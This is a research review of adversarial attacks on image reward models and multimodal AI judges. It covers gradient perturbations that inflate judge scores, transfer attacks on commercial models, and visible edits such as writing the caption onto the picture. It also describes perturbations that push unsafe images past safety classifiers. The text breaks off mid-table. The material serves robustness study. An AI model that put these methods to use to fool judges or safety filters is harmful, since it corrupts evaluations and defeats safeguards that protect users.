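There appears to be no published experiment that raises the scores of HPSv2, PickScore or ImageReward by changing an image's pixels only slightly. This is surprising because all three are public and widely used. The direct evidence on aesthetic predictors consists of Murray and Gordo's test and the benchmark's results for NIMA. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which is often used to filter web images, also seems to be untested. Duan and colleagues do manipulate image reward models, but by poisoning the models' training data.

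Kim and Sim come closest, with their measure of HPSv2's reward sharpness:

sharpness = average of [ s(v) − min s(v + δ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ < ρ

This measures how far the score can fall when the image v changes by a perturbation δ shorter than ρ. To first order, the score can rise by as much as it can fall, so a sharp scorer should also be easy to push upwards. But Kim and Sim estimate the fall with a single gradient step and limit only the overall length of the perturbation, which allows large changes to a few pixels. They use the measure to study training, so their results don't show how much an attacker could gain at 2/255 or 8/255.

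Without direct tests, we can argue from how these models are built. HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP design, which *ReNO* (2024) identifies as ViT-H/14, while ImageReward builds on BLIP. The LAION predictor is a small network whose only input is a CLIP vector, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

All of these scorers are differentiable from the score back to the pixels, so an attacker can run standard projected gradient ascent on them. If a scorer uses only the image's vector, a perturbation that gives a bad picture the vector of a good one also gives it the good picture's score. Ganz and Elad moved CLIP's image vectors a long way towards a chosen text by changing each pixel value by at most two steps. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it is probably vulnerable too.

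The size of the effect is less certain. Ganz and Elad attacked ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model without preference training, and fine-tuning on human choices could have made the score more or less sensitive. The size also depends on the layers after the encoder. The LAION predictor ignores the caption, so an attacker has to move the image vector in whatever direction raises its small network's score, which may be easier or harder than moving it towards a text. The inference is weaker still for ImageReward, since none of these attacks targeted BLIP, and weakest for *HPSv3*, whose backbone is a full vision-language model.

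A simple experiment that is still missing would be to perturb the images of the lowest-scoring generator on HPSv2's benchmark at 2/255, check whether their scores rise by the four points needed to reach the top, and compare the result with random noise of the same size. Human raters could judge whether the perturbed images look different from the originals.

This evidence applies less directly to large multimodal judges than to any of the reward models. The 14 benchmark metrics whose size Antsiferova and colleagues list have between 2 million and 153 million parameters, while large judges have billions. The average gain also shows no trend with size that could be extrapolated to judges. FPR, with 17 million parameters, had the largest average gain, MetaIQA, with 13 million, had one of the smaller ones, and TReS, the largest of the 14, fell in between. Judges also reach their scores through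 a judging protocol. Only attacks on the judges themselves, like those Wang and colleagues ran on 11 judging methods, can show whether they are as easy to manipulate as the metrics.

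## White-box experiments on multimodal judges

With full access to the weights of two open judges, Wang and colleagues raised the average score under all six quality protocols they tested. The increases ranged from 0.7 to 35.6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the judge and protocol. Their framework, RobustMLLMJudge, came out in June 2026 and appears to be the broadest white-box test of image judges so far.

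Wang and colleagues tested two judges, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. The test images were 750 pictures that DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, had made from prompts in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark for such generators. Of the six protocols, VQAScore is based on a probability, and Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) and TIFA are based on the number of correct answers to small questions. In the other three, the judge writes a rating. These are VIEScore, a prompt from the benchmark T2I-CompBench++, and a prompt that Wang and colleagues label "Fooling", which comes from earlier research on judges' biases. They rescaled every score to a maximum of 100 and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

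### What the attack aims at

An attacker who has the weights could try to maximise the score itself. This is straightforward for VQAScore, which is a probability and so has a gradient. A written rating has no useful gradient, because the judge picks a word and a small change to the pixels usually doesn't change that word. Wang and colleagues also argue that a perturbation fitted to one protocol's score may fail on another. They therefore chose an objective not tied to any one protocol and graded the same altered images under all six.

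The objective has two parts. For the first, a language model breaks the caption into yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and positions, and the attack makes "Yes" a more likely answer to all of them. The second part concerns the judge's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model computes from the image and the prompt before it answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of other, unaltered pictures that had scored highly, and pulled the attacked picture's hidden state towards that average. In outline, the attack maximises

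average log P("Yes" | altered image, question) − λ × squared distance from the high-scoring average

where λ sets the weight of the second part.

The logarithm gives most weight to the questions that the judge most firmly answers with "no". Raising the probability of "Yes" from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the natural logarithm, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds only 0.7. This helps an attacker whose image lacks a requested object, because the question about that object is the one lowering the score.

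### Scores before and after

The table gives average scores. "Simpler attack" is the strongest of the older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted. It makes the judge more likely to write out the caption when given the picture. The last column gives the full attack's score increase as a share of the gap between the unaltered pictures' score and the maximum.

| Judge and protocol | Unaltered | Random noise | Simpler attack | Full attack | Share of missing points gained |
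|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, VQAScore | 63.0 | 62.5 | 79.8 | 98.6 | 96% |
| LLaVA, DSG | 87.4 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 98.1 | 85% |
| LLaVA, TIFA | 84.8 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 60% |
| LLaVA, VIEScore | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 7% |
| LLaVA, T2I-CompBench++ | 84.3 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 26% |
| LLaVA, Fooling | 84.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 23% |
| Qwen, VQAScore | 75.4 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 55% |
| Qwen, DSG | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 96.6 | 81% |
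| Qwen, TIFA | 87.8 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 72% |
| Qwen, VIEScore | 82.0 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 62% |
| Qwen, T2I-CompBench++ | 83.4 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 94.6 | 67% |
| Qwen, Fooling | 81.0 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 68% |

Random noise moved none of the 12 averages by more than 0.8 points, so the large rises come from the direction of the image changes, not their size. Safety scores also rose on both judges.

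The choice of objective mattered a great deal. Three other attacks, adapted from earlier work, steer a picture towards a target picture or text, and none changed any average score by more than 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the target they used. They had no ideal version of the graded picture to aim at, so they used the same picture with the caption laid over it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers commonly use white-box attacks to characterise the upper bound of a system's vulnerability. But any particular attack shows only that a rise of a certain size is possible, and a better attack may achieve more. For example, the simpler attack raised Qwen's VIEScore by 2.7 points, while the stronger one raised it by 11.2 within the same budget.

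### How far the attack generalises

VQAScore and DSG are poor tests of generality because Wang and colleagues used DSG's procedure to write the small questions and added one VQAScore-style question about the whole caption. High scores under these two protocols mostly show that the optimisation reached its target. The other four protocols are more informative, since their questions and prompts were not used in the first half of the objective.

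TIFA is the closest of the four to the target because many of its questions also take a yes-or-no answer. It also includes multiple-choice questions, which help check whether the perturbation merely makes the judge agree with everything, since a tendency to answer "yes" would not help it choose between red, blue and green. TIFA scores rose by about 9 points on each judge, but Wang and colleagues do not break down the rise by question type, so most of it could have come from the yes-or-no questions.

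The written ratings are a stronger test because the judge has to produce a number. Qwen's ratings rose by 11 to 13 points. The attack produced high ratings without targeting them, which suggests that the altered pictures changed what the judge took to be in them. A useful further control would be to ask the judge about things that are in neither the caption nor the picture. If it also reported seeing those, a general tendency to agree would explain more of the result.

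### Why the protocols differ

Some of the variation comes from how a protocol turns the judge's output into a score. Suppose a perturbation raises the probability of "Yes" to a question from 20% to 45%. This adds 25 points if the protocol uses the probability as the score, but nothing if it counts answers, because "No" is still more likely. Raising the probability to 55% flips the answer, which adds about 17 points if the caption produced six questions. Written marks also change in jumps. If a judge always writes its most likely mark, it still writes 8 after a perturbation that leaves "8" at 50% and "9" at 40%.

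Image perturbations can greatly change a model's output probabilities without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (August 2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which tested four open models on questions about images. They used the same budget of 8/255 and rejected any perturbation that changed a single character of the model's answer. They still lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

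They measured the damage with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. They tried seven ways of measuring confidence on each of 12 combinations of model and question set, and the median AUROC before the attack was between 0.72 and 0.83. After the attack, confidence based on the probabilities of the answer's words had an AUROC below 0.07 in all 12 combinations. VQAScore relies on a similar probability, so an attack could make a judge's scores badly wrong while its visible answers looked entirely normal.

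That explains why LLaVA's VQAScore rose so much more than its VIEScore, but not why Qwen's written ratings rose almost as much as its VQAScore. The two judges must also differ in how the picture affects their written ratings.

When Wang and colleagues blurred the pictures as a control, Qwen's three written ratings fell by 7 to 12 points, but LLaVA's changed by less than one. LLaVA's ratings seem to depend little on what the picture looks like, which fits Ku and colleagues' earlier finding that LLaVA's VIEScore marks correlated with human ratings at below 0.1. A judge that gives almost every picture a 9 is hard to manipulate, but its marks are also of little use. LLaVA's rise of 0.7 points is therefore weak evidence that VIEScore is a robust protocol. Qwen, whose ratings responded to blur, gained 11.2 points under the same protocol.

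LLaVA's written marks may move more when they start lower. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judge on a different task, in which vision-language models review scientific papers. The reviewer reads a paper's text and figures and gives eight marks from 1 to 10, for qualities such as soundness and clarity. The marks had plenty of room to rise because human reviewers had rejected the papers or leaned towards rejecting them, and the prompt required the model to cap a mark at 7 if it found a notable weakness.

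Zhao and colleagues attacked the figures of 120 papers but not the text. They used three standard gradient methods on three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. The sum of the eight marks, which can rise by at most 72 points, rose by 9 to 14 on average. On LLaVA, the rise was 9.2 to 14.0 points, or about 1.1 to 1.7 per mark.

Altered pixels can substantially change the scores that the same LLaVA model writes. However, Zhao and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but do not state the limit on their size, and they report no result for random noise of the same size. Without that control, some of the rise in scores might come from a general sensitivity to altered figures or from variation between generated reviews.

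### Ablations and larger budgets

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, testing parts of the objective separately. Since the attacker wants a high score, an obvious alternative to targeting "Yes" is to push the judge towards writing "100.0". The results below are for LLaVA, without the hidden-state part of the objective.

| Protocol | Change when aiming at "100.0" | Change when aiming at "Yes" |
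|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | −1.6 | +36.5 |
| DSG | −0.4 | +10.6 |
| TIFA | +1.4 | +9.1 |
| VIEScore | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | +2.7 | +3.6 |

The target "100.0" barely works as a general attack, though it does about as well as "Yes" on the two written ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute its weakness to length, because "100.0" takes several tokens to write, which spreads the gradient over several targets, while "Yes" takes one. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues similarly found longer outputs harder to force. But if length were the only cause, "100.0" should do badly on the written ratings too. A simpler reading is that each target works best on protocols that ask for that kind of answer, so pushing a judge to write a high number doesn't help on protocols that don't ask for one.

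In the same table, LLaVA's average VIEScore rating rose by only 0.6, even when the attack directly targeted a top mark. This is consistent with its VIEScore ratings hardly depending on the image, but "100.0" may also have been a poor target, since VIEScore ratings run from 0 to 10.

The ablation gives little evidence that the hidden-state part of the objective helps, at least for quality scores on LLaVA. The "Yes" part alone accounts for nearly all of the effect there, and adding the hidden-state part changed the five averages by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that pictures a judge rates highly share a region of its hidden states, and that steering pictures into this region makes the attack general. The hidden-state part might have contributed more on Qwen, where the written ratings moved much more, but there is no matching ablation of Qwen's quality scores.

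In tests on Qwen with DSG, TIFA, VIEScore and T2I-CompBench++, the full attack's gains levelled off once the limit on pixel changes exceeded about 12/255, and two weaker attacks did worse as the limit rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger changes leave visible flaws, which the judge then penalises. The full attack's gains probably also levelled off because its scores were close to the top of the scale, with all four averages already between 93 and 97 at 8/255.

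### Newer and larger judges

Two judges with 7 billion parameters each are a narrow basis for claims about judges in general. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025, and both are far weaker than current models. No one seems to have independently replicated RobustMLLMJudge, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues extend the white-box evidence to four other models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, all from 2024 or later.

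In one experiment, a separately trained model received the image, the question and another model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. This model, called a verifier, functions as a multimodal judge. Each of the four models served as verifier for the other three, giving 12 pairs. The attack used the verifier's gradient, again without changing the answer being judged.

Across all 12 pairs, the verifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.287. For three pairs, the researchers could compute the verifier's gradient only approximately, which may have weakened the attack. In the other nine, average AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.223. All nine ended between 0.06 and 0.35, which means the verifiers tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

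These numbers are not directly comparable with the rises Wang and colleagues reported. Khanmohammadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew which answers were correct and could lower the scores of good answers as well as raise those of bad ones. Someone submitting work for grading would normally only try to raise their own score, which would distort the ranking less. The verifiers were also mediocre before the attack. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the earlier findings as a quirk of two old models. It leaves open how judges with hundreds of billions of parameters would fare, since only the companies that run the closed ones can carry out white-box tests on them.

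### Whether the extra points were unearned

Some of the points gained may have been deserved, even though a change of at most 8/255 can't add a missing object to a picture. DALL-E 3 is a capable generator, and many of the 750 pictures probably matched their captions well. When a judge wrongly marks an object as absent, an attack that changes the answer to "Yes" makes the score more accurate. An attack can also make VQAScore more accurate by raising the probability of "Yes", which may be only 70% for a picture that matches perfectly. Wang and colleagues report averages over all the pictures and do not separate those that really failed their prompts.

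On a leaderboard, the attacker gains an unfair advantage either way, because the judge's mistakes still lower rivals' scores. But the difference matters to anyone asking whether judges will approve bad work. Ganz and Elad's test of CLIP avoided this problem by using images that plainly did not deserve higher scores. A similar test for judges would pair each picture with another picture's caption and measure how far the attack could raise a score that ought to be near zero. High starting scores also limit what the current experiment can show. Before the attack, 10 of the 12 averages were above 80, so an attack that could lift a picture from 20 to 90 would look the same as one that could only lift it from 80 to 90.

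### Whether people would notice

Wang and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible but report no human check of the altered pictures and no perceptual measure such as LPIPS. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured visibility at 8/255 in their attacks on models' own confidence. The average LPIPS distance between original and altered pictures was 0.067, where zero means no difference. Saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Average SSIM was 0.892, compared with 0.967 for the JPEG.

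By these measures, the perturbation is roughly as noticeable as a slight crop and clearly more noticeable than light compression. Khanmohammadi and colleagues add that close inspection reveals it on a minority of pictures, and make "no claim of invisibility". The most affected pictures had LPIPS distances above 0.3. Wang and colleagues used different pictures and a different objective, so their perturbations could be somewhat more or less visible. The evidence supports calling an 8/255 perturbation hard to notice on most pictures, but not calling it imperceptible.

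Testing the judges with smaller perturbations would settle much of this. Ganz and Elad's attack on CLIP needed only 2/255, and one of Xiaosen Wang and colleagues' attacks on vision-language models needed 4/255. The evidence for invisible manipulation would be much stronger if attacks at those limits raised judges' scores about as much as the headline attacks did at 8/255, and people couldn't tell the altered pictures from the originals.

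### How precise the averages are

Wang and colleagues report scores to three decimal places but give no error bars or repeated runs. Their absence hardly matters for the biggest effects. If the change in LLaVA's VQAScore had a standard deviation of 40 points across pictures, the standard error over 750 pictures would be 40/√750, or about 1.5 points, which is much smaller than the 35.6-point rise.

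Small effects are less certain. If the standard deviation were 10 points, also an illustrative figure, the standard error would be about 0.4. LLaVA's VIEScore rise of 0.7 would then be only about two standard errors from zero, and the gap of 0.2 between aiming at "100.0" and aiming at "Yes" would be too small to distinguish from noise. Khanmohammadi and colleagues were more careful. They saved the altered pictures as ordinary 8-bit images and repeated their attack on models' confidence with three random seeds. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was at most 0.046.

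The averages also don't show how the gains were spread across pictures. Qwen's average VQAScore of 89.0 after the attack could mean that nearly every picture scored about 89, or that most scored close to 100 and about a tenth stayed near zero. In the second case, an attacker who can generate several candidate pictures would discard the low-scoring ones and submit the rest.

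## Tests on judges whose weights are hidden

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders can't run white-box attacks on judges built on them. Researchers have instead tried transfer attacks and visible edits, such as writing the caption across the picture. In published tests, some visible edits clearly raised commercial judges' scores, while faint perturbations raised GPT-5's average scores by less than one point out of 100. Other experiments suggest that better transfer attacks could have larger effects.

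### Transfer to relatives of the attacked model

Wang and colleagues first tried their perturbations on larger versions of the models they had attacked. They altered the pictures using LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a budget of 8/255, and had the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen grade them. The table shows changes in average score, out of 100.

| Protocol | Qwen 7B, white-box | Qwen 32B, transfer | Qwen 32B, random noise | LLaVA 13B, transfer | LLaVA 13B, random noise |
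|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +13.6 | +11.4 | −0.1 | +13.4 | −1.2 |
| DSG | +14.3 | +5.6 | +0.2 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| TIFA | +8.7 | +4.7 | 0.0 | +11.1 | −0.6 |
| VIEScore | +11.2 | +4.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | +11.2 | +6.1 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Fooling | +13.0 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +2.1 | −0.6 |

Every transferred attack did better than random noise. On the larger Qwen, the rise in VQAScore was 84% as large as in the white-box test, and the rises in the three written ratings were between 28% and 54% as large. The larger model also scored the unaltered pictures higher under five of the six protocols, which left less room for a rise.

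Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 use the same frozen CLIP encoder, but the attack raised VQAScore by 35.6 points on the smaller model, which it targeted, and by only 13.4 points on the larger one. Much of the white-box effect must therefore have depended on the layers after the encoder, which differ between the two models.

Wang and colleagues also tested models that other developers had fine-tuned for scoring. LLaVA-Reward is a reward model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL on human preferences, and PerspectiveVision is a safety classifier fine-tuned from LLaVA. They perturbed harmful images from the HADES collection to make each one resemble an unrelated harmless scene. Perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-VL raised LLaVA-Reward's average safety score from 34.8 to 61.7, while random noise raised it only to 36.7. Perturbations computed on LLaVA raised PerspectiveVision's score from 26.5 to 60.7, while noise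 raised it to 29.5.

The whole rise in these safety scores is an error, because changing an unsafe picture's pixels by at most 8/255 doesn't make it safer. The quality tests are weaker evidence because some of the extra points may have been deserved. The LLaVA-Reward result is also the closest to direct evidence about preference reward models, although the experiment measured the model's safety score and not its preference for better pictures.

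The original VQAScore model, CLIP-FlanT5, is more distantly related to LLaVA but also has a CLIP encoder. Perturbations computed on LLaVA raised CLIP-FlanT5's average score by 6.9 points, while noise lowered it by 0.2.

Fine-tuning an open model and keeping the result private therefore gives a company limited protection, because an attacker who knows or guesses the original model can compute the perturbation on it.

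### Transfer to GPT-5 and Gemini

The effect nearly disappeared on GPT-5, which has no known relation to Qwen. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 pictures altered using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and asked for written ratings under three protocols.

| Protocol | GPT-5, unaltered | Change under the full attack | Change under the simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEScore | 78.5 | +0.22 | −0.41 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 83.9 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
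| Fooling | 78.9 | +0.02 | −2.27 |

They also report that the full attack raised scores under all three protocols on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller Google model. They describe the transfer as robust and conclude that attackers can compromise commercial judges without knowing their weights.

The numbers for GPT-5 don't support that conclusion. Plain noise moved Qwen 32B's average by up to 0.8 points, more than any of the full attack's gains on GPT-5, and there is no noise result for GPT-5. If the standard error were about 0.4, the illustrative figure used earlier for LLaVA, the largest gain of 0.70 would be just under two standard errors from zero, and the other two gains would be well within one.

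There may still be a small real effect. All six tests, counting Gemini, showed a rise. That would have a 1 in 64 chance if each test were an independent coin toss, but the tests aren't independent because they all use the same altered pictures. Even if the effect is real, a gain of 0.2 or 0.7 points would help an attacker only in a very close contest.

### Attacks on commercial models' image descriptions

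Despite the GPT-5 result, experiments on a related task show that commercial models are vulnerable to faint perturbations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe a photograph as if it were a different picture chosen by the attacker. Their method, M-Attack, changes the photograph so that three open CLIP encoders map random crops of it to vectors close to those of the chosen picture.

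They tested 100 photographs at three budgets, with the following success rates.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The headline figures come from perturbations of 16/255, twice the budget in Wang and colleagues' tests. Even an 8/255 perturbation is visible on some pictures on close inspection, so the 95% is weak evidence about changes that people can't see. The 82% at 8/255 is more relevant, and the 26% at 4/255 is even more relevant.

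Later work has extended these attacks to newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) concentrates the changes on the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answers. One version of the attack finds those parts by querying the commercial model about 121 times per picture, and another queries only an open model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that developed M-Attack, reduces the noise in that attack's gradients by averaging over many crops. Both papers also tested the original M-Attack, which gives a rough comparison across generations.

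| Target model | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

The results come from three papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the variation. Still, newer models were not consistently more resistant. OpenAI's newest model in the table resisted M-Attack better than its predecessors did, while Anthropic's newest resisted it much less well. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table gives the newer attack's rates for the version that queries the target. Without queries, the rates were 93% and 64%, respectively.

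Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report success rates at smaller budgets, but these need checking because all five are identical to those that Li and colleagues published for a different attack on older models. This is probably not a coincidence. The reported rates at 4/255 were 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at 8/255 they were 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini.

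### What counts as success

In these papers, the commercial model describes both the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and another language model rates how similar the descriptions are. The attack counts as successful if the similarity reaches about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.8, the success rate fell from 97% to 28% on GPT-5, from 85% to 29% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 70% to 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues also used a keyword test. At 16/255, GPT-4o's description matched every keyword for the chosen picture in only 13% of cases.

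Human checks support the lenient threshold. Three people who did not know the automatic verdicts checked 300 of the answers for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. They judged that 77.7% matched the intended content, close to the automatic figure of 79.3%. The attacks seem usually to change the main subject of a description but rarely to transfer the details. A judge checking a caption about three flamingos in a meadow depends on those details.

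In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured a wider gap between changing an answer and controlling it. They tried to make four open vision-language models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in answers to ordinary questions. Using a perturbation budget of 16/255, they compared 6,615 pairs of answers to the clean and altered images. The perturbation changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but content related to the target phrase appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the phrase itself in two.

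How often answers changed also depended heavily on the model. BLIP-2's answers stayed the same in all 2,205 of its pairs, while nearly every answer from the other three models changed. The 0.756% figure doesn't carry over to judges, because Liu and Lao used a two-stage method that loses some of the target in the process, and because getting a model to produce an exact phrase is harder than getting a judge to give a higher score.

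Wang and colleagues' perturbations may have raised GPT-5's rating by 10 points on some pictures and lowered it by 10 on others, leaving the average almost unchanged. An attacker who could query the judge would then submit only the pictures whose ratings rose. Publishing the rating change for each picture, along with the changes from random noise and from grading the same file repeatedly, would show whether this is possible.

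### Why judges might still be vulnerable

Unwanted disturbance can't fully explain the gap between scores and descriptions, because M-Attack often does produce the intended subject in descriptions. The attacks also differ. Wang and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single 7-billion-parameter model, mainly to elicit the answer "Yes". M-Attack uses several encoders at once, and Li and colleagues found that dropping this feature cut its success by about 40%. Wang and colleagues cite M-Attack but did not test it on judges, so their GPT-5 result is better read as the failure of one transfer attack than as evidence that GPT-5 is a robust judge.

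M-Attack needs a picture to imitate, which limits its use on a quality leaderboard. A contestant who already had a picture that matched the caption could submit it, unless the rules required entries to come from the contestant's own generator. The attack is much better suited to safety filters, because someone trying to get an unsafe picture past a filter can imitate any harmless photograph. A judge that sees the harmless subject should give the picture a high safety score. No published experiment seems to have tried this on a commercial safety judge.

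*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) comes closer to a judging task, since it asks small commercial models whether a picture and a text match. Its best attack, computed on an open model called ALBEF, succeeded on about 72% of pairs with GPT-4.1-mini, 50% with GPT-5-mini and 35% with GPT-5-nano. However, the attack changes the text as well as the picture, and someone submitting an image for grading usually can't change the text. Attacks of this kind also normally try to make a matching pair look mismatched, so the results don't show that perturbations can make a bad match look good.

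### Visible edits on deliberately bad pictures

Researchers have tested visible edits more directly on commercial judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, built a benchmark called FRAME with 500 pictures, 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. Many of the pictures contain deliberate mistakes. For example, the researchers might take an instruction asking for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow, have DALL-E 3 draw four flamingos in a tropical rainforest instead, and ask the judge to grade the picture against the original instruction.

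Human annotators also gave every picture a score between 1 and 5. The average was 2.57, and only 60 pictures scored above about 4. The pictures in FRAME therefore leave plenty of room for undeserved score increases, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' quality tests.

Hwang and colleagues tried eight edits:

- drawing boxes around the main objects
- writing the words "Reference Image" on the picture
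- writing one keyword from the instruction on it
- writing the whole instruction on it
- brightening it
- adjusting its gamma, which changes the contrast and mid-tones
- adding a black border
- applying a beauty filter to faces

The eight judges included four closed OpenAI models. The table gives results for three of these and two open models, averaged over the five kinds of picture. The boxes column excludes outdoor scenes because Hwang and colleagues did not use that edit on them.

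| Judge | Unedited score | Instruction written on | Boxes | Black border | Brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

Writing the instruction on the picture was the most reliable trick and raised the average score for every judge and every kind of picture. Boxes had the largest effect on GPT-4o, whose average for indoor scenes went from 1.14 to 2.05. Hwang and colleagues report this as an 80% rise, but their percentages can mislead because the starting scores are low. For instance, GPT-4.1's 18% gain from boxes on animal pictures is 0.21 points.

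The weaker edits are harder to assess because, with 100 pictures of each kind, a change of a few hundredths of a point could easily be chance. The beauty filter raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for the other four.

Hwang and colleagues also count how often an edit raised a judge's average score for one kind of picture. They call GPT-4o-mini the most robust judge on this measure, at 64.71%, compared with 67.65% for GPT-4o. These are 22 and 23 of 34 combinations, a difference of one. Edits with no real effect would raise about half the averages, or 17. A few edits clearly inflate scores, but the evidence that visible changes generally do so is weaker.

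The human scores help show which gains made a judge less accurate. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave unedited outdoor scenes an average of 2.86, almost the same as the annotators' 2.84. With the instruction written on the images, its average rose to 3.99, more than a point above the annotators' average. GPT-4o was much harsher than the annotators, assuming both used the same scale. It gave unedited indoor scenes an average of 1.14, while the annotators gave them 2.48. The edit raised GPT-4o's average to 2.05, which was closer to the human score. The edit would still be unfair in a contest, because unedited pictures would be marked more harshly.

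### Why Wang and colleagues found weaker effects

Wang and colleagues tried three similar edits and found mostly small effects. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, translucent caption text raised scores by 0.4 to 0.9 points out of 100 under the six quality protocols, while boxes and black padding changed them by −0.7 to +0.2 points. The caption text had the only large effect, raising VQAScore on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 7.9 points.

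Wang and colleagues took their "Fooling" prompt from Hwang and colleagues, and both teams tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on DALL-E 3 pictures. Under that prompt, the caption text raised the judge's average score by only 0.1 points out of 100. Hwang and colleagues reported 0.21 points, which would be about 4 out of 100 if their scale ran from 0 to 5.

The starting scores probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues' pictures already averaged 88 out of 100 with this judge, while the FRAME pictures averaged roughly half the maximum. Text claiming that a picture shows three flamingos can't raise the score much if the judge already detects three flamingos. The text may also have been easier to read in Hwang and colleagues' version. If starting scores are the main reason, the near-zero effects in Wang and colleagues' tests are weak evidence about bad pictures, which a cheating contestant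 would most want to disguise.

The same reasoning applies to the faint perturbations that had little effect on GPT-5. GPT-5 scored the unaltered images between 78 and 84, so it is not yet known how a transfer attack would affect an image that GPT-5 would otherwise score at 30.

### Text in the picture

The phrase "Reference Image" is a partial control for the other text edits because it adds text without describing the scene. It lowered GPT-4o's average score for every kind of picture, by 0.4% to 7.6%, whereas the full instruction raised it by 7.5% to 44.1%, so the content of the words mattered for GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores rose by 7.4% to 36.6% even with "Reference Image", though the instruction had a much larger effect.

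Judges also rely too heavily on text outside the picture. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined judges that grade written answers about images. When the image and the text conflicted, the judges tended to reward a plausible answer over one that described the image correctly. Someone who controls the answer could exploit this without altering the image. The same flaw may make a judge harder to manipulate with faint perturbations, because it gives the image little weight.

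### Pairwise comparison and warnings in the prompt

Some leaderboards ask a judge to choose between two pictures instead of grading each one. Hwang and colleagues tested whether this prevents manipulation, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They generated a second set of pictures with the same settings as the original set and had the judge compare the two in both orders, to cancel any preference for position. For four of the five kinds of picture, the original set won no more often than the second. After they edited the original set, it won more often, so comparing pictures did not prevent manipulation.

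Combining two edits added little on most pictures. For animals, the best pair raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by 14.2%, compared with 14.0% for the best single edit. The difference was larger for indoor scenes, where the figures were 22.9% and 17.1%. Even these gains are probably a little too high, because Hwang and colleagues tried every pair and reported the most effective one.

They also tried to fix the problem by changing the judge's prompt. One version told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes that didn't affect how well the picture matched the instruction, and another asked it to reason step by step before scoring. The results below exclude outdoor scenes.

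| Edit | Standard prompt | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
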